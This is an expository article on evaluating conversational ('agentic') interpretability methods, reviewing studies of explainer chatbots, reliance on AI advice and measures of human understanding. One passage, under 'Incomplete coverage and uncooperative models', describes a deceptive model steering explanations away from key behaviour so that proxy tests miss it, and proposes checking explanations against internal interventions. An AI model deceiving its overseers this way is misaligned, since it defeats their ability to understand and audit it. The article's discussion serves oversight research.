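# Evaluating interpretability methods in which humans are part of the algorithm

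## Why explanation by conversation is hard to evaluate

Interpretability research tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Researchers build methods that produce explanations, and they then have to show that people understand the system better with the explanations than without them. For most of the field's history, an explanation was a fixed object such as a picture or a list. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, have made it possible for the explanation to be a conversation, in which what the model writes next depends on what the person has just said.

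Saliency maps and SHAP values are examples of fixed explanations. A saliency map is a heat map of the image regions that most influenced a classifier's prediction. SHAP assigns each input feature, such as a patient's age or blood pressure, a number for its contribution to one prediction. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) counts both among the methods developed for models with a well-defined mapping from static inputs to outputs. Once the software has computed the map or the list of values, anyone can print, criticise or recompute it, and every participant in a study can look at the same one.

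Suppose a teacher and a programmer each ask a language model why it rates one answer to a question above another. The teacher accepts the model's first explanation but asks for an example, while the programmer doubts it and proposes a counterexample. From the model's next message onwards, they are reading different explanations, so an evaluator of the method has to decide what to score.

### Agentic interpretability

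Been Kim, John Hewitt, Neel Nanda, Noah Fiedel and Oyvind Tafjord of Google DeepMind named this approach in June 2025 in a position paper, *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. The paper proposes a research direction and reports no experiments. It defines a method as agentic interpretability if it "proactively assists human understanding in a multi-turn interactive process". The method must do this by developing and using a mental model of the user, and the process must in turn help the user form a better mental model of the LLM.

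A mental model here is a person's working picture of how a system behaves, or a system's representation of what a person knows. The term comes from cognitive science, where it means an internal representation that people build to reason about the world and that may well be incomplete.

The definition has three components. The first is proactive assistance, in which the model takes the initiative, for instance by clarifying a point the user did not ask about or suggesting something to explore. The second is interaction over several turns, which lets the user and the model refine an explanation step by step. The third is mutual mental models. The LLM keeps some representation of what the user knows and misunderstands, and the user gradually forms a picture of the LLM. The LLM's representation can be implicit, as when earlier messages shape a later answer, or explicit, as in a structured record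 of what the user has understood so far. Kim and colleagues argue that without either kind of representation, the model has to guess what the user needs, and the user has to keep repeating background information, such as that they have never studied string theory.

"Because We Have LLMs, We Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability" contrasts explanation by conversation with "inspective" interpretability, which opens up a model and examines its insides. The paper treats human understanding as valuable in itself, beyond its use for tasks such as debugging, because it aims to help people keep up with increasingly capable systems. This complicates evaluation, since a method could help someone finish a task and still leave them with a poor understanding of the model.

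*Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses "agentic interpretability" differently, to describe data-science tools that AI agents, rather than people, can interpret. The paper is a useful contrast for other reasons, discussed below.

### The person as part of the algorithm

Many AI methods keep a human "in the loop". Typically, a person reacts to the system's output and the developers treat the reaction as feedback. Kim and colleagues argue that conversational explanation involves the person more closely, and call this human-entangled-in-the-loop. The person's replies and changing understanding are part of the method, so an evaluation without the replies could assess only the opening message.

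Results are hard to reproduce because the participants are part of the procedure, so a second laboratory with different participants cannot rerun it. Even the same participants could not repeat it faithfully, because they would already have learned something the first time.

Conversational explainers are also hard to compare in a controlled way. A researcher can compare two kinds of heat map by computing both for the same photograph, but with two conversational explainers only the opening question can be held constant, because people will then ask each explainer different things. Randomly assigning enough participants to the two explainers can still show whether one does better on average, but it measures the combined effect of the explainer's answers and the questions people go on to ask.

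It is also hard to isolate a single variable. Suppose a researcher instructs an explainer to write shorter messages and finds that people understand more. The shorter messages may also have prompted more follow-up questions, which brought more examples and kept people in the conversation longer. Any of these changes could explain the gain. In an outside review of the proposal, Zhu and colleagues also conclude that the resulting interpretation depends on the particular path the conversation takes.

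Conversations take different paths for two reasons. First, users differ, and not only in expertise. Kim and colleagues point out that even among experts who attended the same school and work on the same project, some would prefer a diagram and others a text. Second, slight changes in the input can alter an LLM's output, sometimes changing its meaning substantially.

The number of possible conversations grows quickly with each exchange. Suppose that a user can react to each message by accepting it, asking for an example or disputing it, and that the model can answer each reaction in two substantively different ways. Each exchange then has 3 × 2 = 6 possible continuations, so a conversation of five exchanges has 6⁵ = 7,776 possible paths, and one of ten exchanges has more than 60 million. If 70 participants each had one five-exchange conversation, a study would cover at most 70 of the 7,776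 paths, or less than 1%. Many paths may leave people with the same understanding, which would make evaluation easier than the count suggests, but an evaluator cannot assume this in advance. Real users can also react in far more than three ways.

Even when researchers plan a conversation in advance, much of it stays open. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from a neighbouring field, covers sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with or flatter users when the facts do not warrant it. Each conversation has ten turns, five from each side, and a language model plays the user, following a fixed plan while reacting to what the assistant writes. The plan keeps each conversation on the same scenario but does not script the wording. Human participants follow no written plan, so an evaluator has even less control over what they say.

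Researchers can try to reduce the variation by fixing the model's settings, usually the random seed and the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token (a word or piece of a word). *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compares repeated runs of AI agents on the same task and finds that they typically diverge within the first few tokens, after which each run builds on different text. Setting the temperature to 0 delays the divergence considerably but does not guarantee identical output. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that servers process requests in batches whose size changes with the load. A different batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. Engineers can remove this effect by making the computation independent of batch size.

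Even a perfectly repeatable model would solve only part of the problem. In the count above, if the model had just one answer to each reaction, the user's reactions alone would still produce 3⁵ = 243 paths.

Another shortcut is to take a question from a recorded conversation and study the model's answer to it alone. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) shows that this is risky. Even when the model received a compressed reconstruction of the earlier conversation, it behaved differently in 30.8% of cases than it did with the full conversation. Researchers can also script the exchange in advance. According to *HARP* (2026), studies of conversational AI often rely on scripted interactions or static prototypes, and such tight control tends to make them less realistic. The loss is greater for agentic interpretability, because a script removes the adaptation to the user that defines the method.

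### Three levels of evaluation

The standard vocabulary for evaluating explanations predates chatbots. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels, according to whether people take part and how realistic their task is. (The second author is the same Been Kim.)

In application-grounded evaluation, real users do a real task with the explanation. If an explanation is meant to help doctors diagnose patients, researchers have doctors use it and check whether their diagnoses improve. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the result with how much an explanation written by another human helps. Application-grounded evaluation provides the most direct evidence available, but it is also the most expensive method.

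Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task so that researchers can recruit lay people. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, or say how an input would have to change for the model to give a different output. In forward simulation, they receive an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Forward simulation is the basis of simulatability, which measures how well someone with an explanation can predict the model's outputs on new inputs.

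In functionally-grounded evaluation, the researcher picks a formal property to stand in for quality, such as the number of features a model uses, and measures it without human participants. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate for kinds of model that experiments with people have already validated, but they also allow it when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

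Researchers in the field have mostly evaluated explanations without people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. Only 128 of them, or 0.7%, had tested an explanation on people. The search relied on keywords in titles and abstracts, so it probably missed some studies, but Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold undercount would bring the share to only 7%.

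The advantage of evaluating without people is speed. Singh and colleagues fit a statistical model to data, print it as text, and give the text to an LLM along with a question about the model's behaviour. In one test, the text contains the equation y = 2.98·x0 + 1.97·x1 + 0.03·x2 + 0.01, and the LLM has to give the prediction when x0 is 2 and the other two inputs are 0. A program can check its response against the right answer, 5.97. Using 43 such tests as the score, a coding agent repeatedly revised the design of the statistical models and produced 467 working variants across nine runs. Singh and colleagues used another 157 tests, held back during the search, to check that the resulting texts were useful beyond the original questions.

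Kim and colleagues concede that agentic interpretability does not readily allow hill-climbing, which means improving a method in small steps against an automatic score. Singh and colleagues could automate their test because the whole explanation existed before anyone read it. In a conversation, most of the explanation does not exist until the user has replied. A language model can write the user's replies instead, which Kim and colleagues recommend as a fast and inexpensive signal during development. But that signal is only as good as the model's imitation of users, and checking the imitation requires people. Conversational methods therefore mostly cannot use the no-people level of evaluation, at least for final evidence.

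### What the conversation is for

What an evaluator should measure depends on what the user wants from the conversation, and Kim and colleagues separate two goals with a little notation. Let x be an input to a language model and y an output. A concept function f takes the pair and returns a value c:

f : (x, y) ↦ c

The function represents the property someone is trying to understand or change. People may define this property themselves, as with "is y a correct answer to x?" or "is y short enough?". It may also be a machine concept, meaning a property defined by the model's own behaviour or internals, as with "would the model refuse x?" or "would the model judge y to be a good response to x?".

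In *case improve*, the user wants the model to do better on a concept people have defined. Call the original model M and the changed model M′. The conversation has succeeded if f(x, M′(x)) is more favourable on average than f(x, M(x)). Kim and colleagues add that M′ should not differ too much from M in other respects, since otherwise one could simply swap in a better model.

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant why its work on a project is poor. The assistant replies that it has a weak grasp of the code base, and suggests adding the documentation to its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before every conversation. Suppose also that its code passes the project's tests on 20 of 50 new tasks without the documentation and on 31 of 50 with it. The ability to change a system as intended is at least concrete evidence of understanding, though a sceptic may object that this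 comparison only measures model improvement.

In *case learn*, the user wants to understand a machine concept. The evaluator tests simulatability for that concept by showing the user a new input x, perhaps with an output y, and comparing the user's guess ĉ with the true value c = f(x, y).

Suppose the concept is the model's own notion of a good response, and that during the conversation the person learns that the model favours flowery language. The person then sees 20 new responses and predicts which ones the model will rate as good. If 16 predictions match the model's ratings, the score is 0.80. On its own that figure says little, because the person might have guessed many of them anyway. If the same person managed 11 out of 20 on a comparable set beforehand, the gain is five responses. (These figures too are invented.)

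The test scores a person's predictions against what the model does. The person does not need to share the model's preference for flowery prose, and gets no credit for repeating what the model said about itself. This matters because, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, language models have little insight into why they perform well or badly. If a model describes its own preferences wrongly, a person who believes the description will predict badly and score lower.

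Sometimes nobody can query f. For example, there may be no way to look up whether a chess position contains a strategic idea that only a machine has mastered. In such cases, Kim and colleagues fall back on an end-task measure, which scores performance on the task the explanation is meant to help with. In chess, this could be whether a player's rating improves. Been Kim had already worked with a different group of researchers to teach chess grandmasters ideas taken from the program AlphaZero.

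The two cases overlap in practice. A programmer may need to learn how a model judges code before they can improve it. The line between human and machine concepts is also blurry, since a model's concept of a good answer partly reflects how people trained and prompted it. Kim and colleagues advise against worrying too much about the classification and suggest choosing whichever evaluation would be more useful.

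### Why every score is a proxy

Kim and colleagues state that it is impossible to evaluate mental models directly, whether the model belongs to the person or to the machine. A researcher can observe what people predict, say, draw or accomplish, and must infer from that what they understand.

Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 studies that tried to elicit people's mental models of AI systems. The methods included interviews, thinking aloud, prediction tests and free drawing. They found that the choice of method depended more on the type of system and the habits of each research community than on any theory of mental models. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, point out in a workshop proposal that each method rests on its own assumptions about what a mental model is, which makes the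 results hard to compare.

Different measures of how well people understand a system can disagree widely. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a dashboard that shows how fairly a job-matching algorithm treats different groups, and tested it on 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers. Their questionnaire had fact questions about terms, simulation questions about what the system would do, and articulation questions that asked for an explanation in the participant's own words. The median score was 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% afterwards, yet most participants correctly identified the group that the algorithm disadvantaged most. How well participants felt they understood the dashboard correlated with their prior familiarity with the subject but not with their tested understanding.

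An evaluator would have called the dashboard a success based on the task alone, but would have had doubts based on the questionnaire alone. The study cannot show how people fare with a conversational explainer, because the dashboard was not one. The gap between the measures is still a warning, especially for case improve, where a good task result can occur alongside a poor grasp of the system.

### Incomplete coverage and uncooperative models

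Kim and colleagues do not claim that their approach suits every purpose. A conversation is an inefficient way to account for every relevant behaviour of a model, because it covers only what the two sides happen to raise. It also leaves no fixed explanation for others to inspect, although the model can write a report at the end.

The more serious limit is that the approach relies on a cooperative model. A deceptive model could steer the conversation away from the behaviour that matters most. Proxy scores might not reveal this, because a person might learn a rule that predicts the model's behaviour on every test input but fails in a situation the evaluator didn't think to include. Kim and colleagues therefore consider inspective methods a better fit for high-stakes work, such as auditing a model for hidden goals.

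They do suggest one way to combine the two, which they call open-model surgery. Researchers would question a model while altering its internal mechanisms, for instance by disabling a connection or amplifying a signal, and compare its explanations with the effects they observe. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with evidence it does not control. The paper proposes this method but does not test it.

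## A chat assistant against a dashboard for a loan model

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested conversational explainable AI (XAI) by giving some people a chat assistant and others a conventional display of the same information, then comparing their decisions. The 306 participants, recruited online, judged loan applications with advice from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Those who could question a language model about the advice seldom kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Their decisions were about as accurate as those of people who got no explanation.

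The advice came from a conventional classifier, and the chat assistants were separate programs that reported on it. Unlike the adaptive explainers discussed below, the assistants did not track what a participant had understood. The experiment therefore tests conversational explanation in general rather than agentic interpretability as Kim and colleagues define it.

### Five conditions, one set of explanations

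Each participant read ten loan applications and judged whether each applicant was creditworthy. Each application listed eleven features, including income, loan amount and credit history. Participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. At both stages they also named the three features that had influenced them most. Without the first answer, nobody could tell whether a person followed the advice or would have given the same answer anyway.

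The conditions differed in how participants could get an explanation of the advice:

- The control group saw the advice alone.
- The dashboard group could open each type of explanation in its own tab.
- The scripted-chat group chose questions from buttons and menus, and the program returned the matching explanation.
- Another group used a scripted chat that also challenged their reasons. If someone had based the first decision on income, for example, the chat could suggest checking how income affects the model's predictions.
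- The language-model group typed questions freely to an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.

All four interfaces with explanations used the same five methods. SHAP explained the current prediction, while a partial dependence plot showed how predictions change in general as one feature varies. A counterfactual gave the smallest change to the application that would reverse the prediction. A what-if tool let participants edit the application and see the new prediction. A decision tree showed the yes-or-no steps leading to the prediction.

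The interfaces offered the same explanation methods, so a difference between the groups can't be due to one having counterfactuals, for example, and another lacking them. However, the groups used the methods differently. Participants with the scripted chats opened partial dependence plots about 14 times each on average, compared with fewer than 4 times for those with the language model, who used SHAP, counterfactuals and the what-if tool more. GPT-4 also elaborated on the results in its own words, so the groups did not read the same explanations.

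### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice. He and colleagues used two measures from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023). Both cover only cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice and one of the two was right. In a yes-or-no task, that includes every initial disagreement.

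Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer when the AI alone was right:

AI reliance = (switched to the AI when it alone was right) / (all cases in which the AI alone was right)

Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person kept their own answer when they alone were right:

self-reliance = (kept own answer when alone in being right) / (all cases in which the person alone was right)

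Ideally, both equal 1. Suppose, as an invented example, that the AI is right about seven loans out of ten, as it was in the experiment. Participant A starts out wrong on three of those seven loans and switches to the AI's answer on two of them, so A's AI reliance is 2/3, or 0.67. On the three loans where the AI is wrong, A starts out right on two and keeps the right answer on one, so A's self-reliance is 1/2, or 0.50. If A changes no other answers, A ends up with seven correct decisions. Participant B adopts the AI's answer every time, so B's AI reliance is 1 and self-reliance is 0. B also ends up with seven correct decisions, so accuracy alone would not distinguish the two participants.

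Researchers have not settled on these measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten took this approach and another ten took an older one, based only on the advice and the final answer. Under the older approach, a person counts as over-relying on the AI even if they made the same mistake before seeing its advice.

### More agreement, similar accuracy

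These are the averages for each group:

| Condition | Time (minutes) | Accuracy | Agreement with AI | AI reliance | Self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 22 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Dashboard | 34 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Scripted chat | 52 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Scripted chat that challenges reasons | 45 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Language-model chat | 62 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.11 |

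Self-reliance was significantly lower in all four groups with explanations than in the control group. It was also significantly lower with the language-model chat than with the dashboard, but He and colleagues found no significant difference between the dashboard and either scripted chat. Even with the dashboard, which involved no conversation, self-reliance was 0.29, compared with 0.57 in the control group. That drop was more than half as large as the one with the language-model chat. Challenging people's reasons did not help significantly either.

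Participants relied on the AI more when they had explanations, but only the scripted chat differed significantly from the control. Even that finding is weak, because the overall test gave p = 0.026 and missed the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that He and colleagues had set to account for testing four hypotheses. The differences in accuracy were not significant (p = 0.059), and every group's average accuracy was below the AI's 70%.

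The published averages show why accuracy hardly changed. A person who always followed the AI would get seven loans right. Each time someone rejects wrong advice they gain a correct answer, and each time they reject right advice they lose one. Let v be the number of justified rejections per person and u the number of unjustified ones. In the control group, final answers went against the AI on 26% of the ten loans and were correct on 62%, so

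v + u = 2.6 and 7 + v − u = 6.2

This gives v = 0.9 and u = 1.7. The same calculation for the language-model chat gives v = 0.2 and u = 0.9. Compared with the control group, people with the chat made 0.7 fewer justified rejections and 0.8 fewer unjustified ones, so the two effects almost cancelled out.

The calculation also suggests that participants were poor at telling good advice from bad, with or without explanations. Since the AI was wrong on three loans in ten, someone who rejected its advice at random would be justified 30% of the time. The share of rejections that were justified was about 35% in the control group, 32% in the dashboard group and 18% in the language-model chat group, though the last figure is based on only about a dozen justified rejections. The control group's higher self-reliance may therefore come more from a general reluctance to change answers than from better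 judgement.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) criticises the usual definition of appropriate reliance for mixing up how likely people are to follow a recommendation with how well they can tell one situation from another, and proposes to separate the two. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) also found that explanations did not make people measurably more discerning. Natural-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but their effect on whether people followed the advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them.

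Each self-reliance score in the study by He and colleagues also depends on at most three decisions, because the AI was wrong on only three loans. A participant who was initially right about only one of those loans could score only 0 or 1. The errors were also hard to spot, because the AI was highly confident in two of the three.

### Feeling informed and deciding well

He and colleagues found no support for their hypothesis that the conversational interface would give users a better understanding of the AI system than the dashboard, although their abstract says it "can bring about a better understanding of the AI system." Questionnaire ratings of understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the two scripted chats. On objective feature understanding, the only measure of understanding that did not rely on self-report, the language-model group did significantly worse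 than all three other groups with explanations.

The evidence on trust is only slightly more favourable. Participants who received explanations rated the AI as more understandable and predictable than the control group did, but the chats had no significant advantage over the dashboard.

Participants rated how far the explanations had helped them understand the influential features. These ratings had almost no correlation with accuracy (r = 0.05), but they correlated positively with agreement with the AI (0.25) and negatively with self-reliance (−0.29). He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something more deeply than they do. A fluent answer from a language model could strengthen that illusion. But prior trust in automation could also explain the correlations, since people who were already inclined to trust automation gave higher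 ratings and had lower self-reliance.

The objective measure also has problems. It compares the three features a participant named as important with the SHAP ranking for that loan. The top feature in the ranking is worth 11 points, the next 10, and so on down to 1, and features lower on the participant's list count for less. The score is the total divided by the best possible total. Information-retrieval researchers call this formula nDCG, and under its usual version, a participant who named the features SHAP ranked fifth, sixth and seventh would still score 0.61.

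More importantly, the question was about the participant's own decision. Someone who knew exactly which features drove the AI, but considered them misleading and based their decision on others, would lose points. Unlike a simulatability test, He and colleagues' measure rewards thinking like the AI as well as understanding it. That would help explain why higher scores went with better accuracy (r = 0.33), even more strongly with agreement (0.47), and with lower self-reliance (−0.30).

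The answers that the researchers treat as correct are also approximations. SHAP is one of several methods for assigning importance to features. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) points out that each such method defines an explanation differently. A participant scored against SHAP could therefore lose points for a ranking that another reasonable method would support.

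*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using a model that is explainable by design. The model predicts bicycle rentals, and its plots show each feature's actual contribution, so the researchers could take the answers to their comprehension questions from the model itself. They trained it on too little data so that it would make noticeable errors. All 42 participants saw the same plots and got help from either a chat assistant or a fixed page of questions and answers. The researchers then took the help away and tested what participants had learned.

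The chat group answered 50% of the questions about the model correctly, against 47% for the other group. For questions about where the model goes wrong, the figures were 34% and 31%. Neither difference was significant, and the chat group's own rental predictions were no better. These results are preliminary and the sample is small, so a modest benefit remains possible. Participants made little use of the available help, and the plots may have been clear enough without it.

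### Time, pay and a late addition

Participants took 22 minutes on average without explanations, 34 with the dashboard and 62 with the language-model chat. Time is a confounder because it could also account for differences in the groups' results. The extra time might have helped the chat users learn more about the AI, which would make the chat look better than it is. It might also have tired them, so that by the later loans they accepted whatever the AI advised. They may have spent some of the extra time typing or waiting for replies.

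Adjusting statistically for time would not easily solve this, because the interface itself affects how long people take. Those who finished quickly with the chat may differ from those who finished quickly with the dashboard. A better test would give every group the same amount of time, or add a dashboard group that has to spend as long as the chat users.

Pay could have added to the problem. Everyone received £4, based on an expected 30 minutes, plus 5 pence for each correct decision. That came to nearly £12 an hour for the average person in the control group but only a little over £4 an hour in the language-model group. Such a small bonus gave participants little financial reason to examine a doubtful recommendation.

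The language-model condition was also a late addition. He and colleagues had preregistered the other four conditions, filing their hypotheses and plans before collecting data, and they assigned people to those four at random. They recruited the 61 people in the language-model group for a follow-up comparison, so those participants may have differed from the rest in ways that random assignment would have evened out. The lowest self-reliance score, 0.11, is therefore an exploratory finding. The drop from 0.57 to 0.29 with the dashboard is better supported because it comes from the preregistered, randomized conditions.

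He and colleagues have published their data and code as *User Interaction Dataset associated with IUI 2025 paper*, so other researchers can check some of these possibilities, such as whether self-reliance fell as the session went on. Independent replication is harder to find. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison, with 57 people checking alerts about attacks on drones, but its averages, standard deviations and test statistics for agreement, switching, AI reliance and self-reliance are identical to those of He and colleagues, to the last published digit. Two experiments with different tasks and participants would not normally produce identical results, so the study cannot count as independent evidence unless the match is explained.

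### The more favourable result from TalkToModel

An earlier comparison strongly favoured conversation. Slack and colleagues built TalkToModel, a system that answers questions about a classifier in ordinary language. A language model translates the user's question into a command, and a program runs it. The system then puts the result into a prewritten sentence, so the language model does not compose the answer.

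The researchers tested TalkToModel on 45 healthcare workers and 13 people with graduate-level training in machine learning. Each participant used it to answer five questions about a diabetes model, and used a popular open-source dashboard to answer five similar ones. One question was whether glucose mattered more than age for the prediction about a particular patient. Participants could also say they couldn't determine the answer.

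The healthcare workers answered 86.2% of the questions with TalkToModel and 74.7% with the dashboard. Of the questions they answered, they got 91.8% right with TalkToModel and 66.1% with the dashboard, so they correctly answered about 79% and 49% of all questions. The difference was larger for the machine-learning group, which scored 94% with TalkToModel and 46% with the dashboard. The median time per question was 76.3 seconds with TalkToModel and 158.8 seconds with the dashboard. Most participants also found TalkToModel easier to use, although only 53.8% of the machine-learning group said they would be more likely to use it than the dashboard in future.

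These results are compatible with those of He and colleagues because the tasks were different. Slack and colleagues asked people to look up facts about a model, which suits a system that finds the right fact quickly. Time is a useful end-task measure here because every participant was working towards a definite answer. But nobody had to decide whether to accept the model's prediction, so the study didn't measure over-reliance. A doctor might learn from TalkToModel that glucose was the main reason for a diagnosis and still not notice that the diagnosis was wrong.

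There is some evidence that conversation can improve decisions too. Zhang (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which people first saw a static explanation and then had their follow-up questions answered. This improved their comprehension and the decisions they made together with the AI.

### Five health workers and a heart-disease model

In October 2026, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla compared a chat assistant with the dashboard software that Slack and colleagues had used, in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*. Both interfaces explained a small decision tree that predicts heart disease, using SHAP, counterfactuals and what-if analysis. Participants with healthcare backgrounds answered six questions with each interface, online and unsupervised. The researchers recruited ten people but excluded five because their answers showed signs of AI assistance or of taking part only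 for the money. With five people left, they ran no significance tests.

Participants tended to find the chat easier to use and clearer than the dashboard, by a median of two points on a five-point scale. They trusted the two interfaces about equally. In follow-up interviews, three participants all recommended combining the chat and the dashboard in one tool.

The most informative result came from asking participants which feature had contributed most to one patient's prediction. With the chat, four of the five gave the right feature. With the dashboard, all five instead named the feature that matters most across all patients. The dashboard shows both rankings side by side, and two participants said they did not know which one the question meant. In the TalkToModel study, nearly half of the healthcare workers' mistakes on the dashboard were likewise on questions about the top features for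 an individual prediction. Part of the advantage of conversation in both studies may therefore come from a confusing dashboard layout, which a designer could fix without adding a chat.

Barbu and colleagues did not measure reliance, but one participant's answer shows how a chat could distort it. When asked to describe the model that made the predictions, the participant said it was Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the language model running the chat. Someone who makes that mistake may judge the predictions by how competent the conversation seems, even though they come from a small decision tree that is wrong about one patient in five.

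## An explainer told to track what the learner understands

The chat assistants in the loan experiment did not track what each person had understood. Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, tested whether people learn more from a language model instructed to do so. Participants rated the instructed model as more attentive to their understanding, but they did no better on a test of the topic than people who had talked to the same model without the instructions.

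The topics were the board game Quarto, the formation of black holes and the human sleep cycle. The study shows how well one language model followed an instruction to adapt, and how an evaluator can check whether the adaptation helps. It doesn't test interpretability, because nobody in the study learned about an AI model.

### One model with two prompts

Fichtel and colleagues recruited participants online and gave each one a topic and up to 15 minutes to chat about it with Llama 3.1, an open-weight language model. One group's system prompt was a single sentence that told the model to explain the topic the user chose. The other group's prompt was longer and also told the model to use monitoring and scaffolding, two terms from research on teaching.

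Monitoring means finding out what the learner understands. The explainer asks diagnostic questions throughout the conversation and checks whether each explanation has worked. Scaffolding means adjusting the explanations and the amount of help in response to the learner's answers, for instance by simplifying a passage or adding context. If someone learning about sleep says that people dream only in REM sleep, a good explainer will notice the mistake through monitoring and correct it through scaffolding before explaining anything that depends on it. In Kim and colleagues' terms, the model builds a mental model of the user through monitoring and uses it in scaffolding.

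The longer prompt forbade the model to suggest topics, which restricted proactive assistance, one part of agentic interpretability. It also introduced monitoring and scaffolding together, so the experiment could not separate their effects.

The same design can be used to test explanations of AI models, but no outside expert can validate the test questions about a machine concept, because the right answers depend on what the model does. Fichtel and colleagues could have a physicist and the head of a sleep laboratory validate theirs. The researchers also chose topics common enough for a language model to explain plausibly. When the topic is the model itself, an explainer could adapt skilfully to a person and still teach them something false.

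### Higher ratings and equal test scores

After the chat, participants judged 14 statements about their topic as correct or incorrect, which measured their objective comprehension. Five multiple-choice questions measured what Fichtel and colleagues call enabledness, the ability to apply the knowledge, for example by reading a graph of someone's sleep over one night. Participants also rated their own comprehension before and after the chat, and they rated how much the explainer had worked with them, including whether it had considered their understanding.

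Three hundred people completed the study. The researchers removed those who had not talked about their assigned topic, which left 277.

| | Plain prompt | Adaptive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 138 | 139 |
| Messages sent by the participant | 8.2 | 9.3 |
| Rating of the explainer's co-construction (1–5) | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Self-rated comprehension, before and after (1–5) | 2.4, 3.7 | 2.5, 3.8 |
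| Objective comprehension | 75.1% | 74.6% |
| Enabledness | 67.0% | 69.5% |

The groups differed significantly in messages and in their rating of the explainer, but not in objective comprehension or enabledness. For black holes, the topic with the largest gap in ratings (4.2 against 3.6), the adaptive group's comprehension was one point lower. An evaluator who relied on ratings would have chosen the adaptive prompt without knowing that it had no measurable effect on learning.

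Fichtel and colleagues used a classifier to label the function of each message. They found that the adaptive explainer tested people's prior knowledge and checked their understanding more often, and that its explainees volunteered more information. But the model's replies were still long, averaging 12 sentences or roughly 210 words, and the researchers observed that it tended towards monologues under both prompts.

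The contrast between the groups may also have been too small to affect learning. A language model with a plain prompt already answers the question a person has just asked, and participants gave it a fairly good rating of 3.7. Fichtel and colleagues also offered everyone a £1.50 bonus, on top of £6, for engaging actively and showing motivation to learn. The bonus may have led people in the plain group to ask the questions that the adaptive explainer would have prompted.

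### How large a benefit the study could detect

A study can miss a real benefit if it has too few participants. The usual formula for comparing two averages gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size δ.

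Scores for objective comprehension had a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. A difference of 5 points is less than one statement out of 14, but it would be a worthwhile gain from changing a prompt. Detecting it takes

n = 2 × 7.84 × 16² / 5² ≈ 161

people per group. With 138 and 139, Fichtel and colleagues had about a 74% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. For a single topic, with about 46 people per group, the chance was only about 32%, so the results by topic say little. A 2-point difference would take about 1,000 people per group. (Fichtel and colleagues used a test based on ranks, which typically needs slightly more people than the formula gives.)

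The study was thus a little small to detect a 5-point difference. Even so, its results make a comprehension benefit that large unlikely for this model, prompt and test. The 95% confidence interval for the adaptive prompt's effect, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about −4.3 to +3.3 points. The interval for enabledness is wider, from about −2.9 to +7.9 points, so the prompt could still have usefully improved how well people applied the knowledge. The enabledness measure is coarse, though, because the test had only five questions and each answer moved a person's score by 20 points.

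### No test before the conversation

Fichtel and colleagues asked participants to rate their own knowledge before the chat, but tested it only afterwards. The researchers feared that seeing the questions first would influence the chat, and testing fairly both before and after would have required two equally difficult questionnaires.

Without a first test, nobody can tell how much participants learned. One statement was that everyone needs the same amount of sleep, which many people could have rejected without help. Guessing also raises the scores. If someone knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, their expected score is k + (1 − k)/2. An average score of 75% therefore implies that participants knew about half the answers on average, and they may have known some of those beforehand.

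A first test would also have made the comparison more precise. If scores before and after have a correlation of r, adjusting for the first score multiplies the required sample by about 1 − r². If r were 0.6, the required 161 people per group would fall to about 103, and the study would have been large enough. Researchers could write two versions of the test and give half the participants version A first and the other half version B first, so that any difference in difficulty affects both groups equally.

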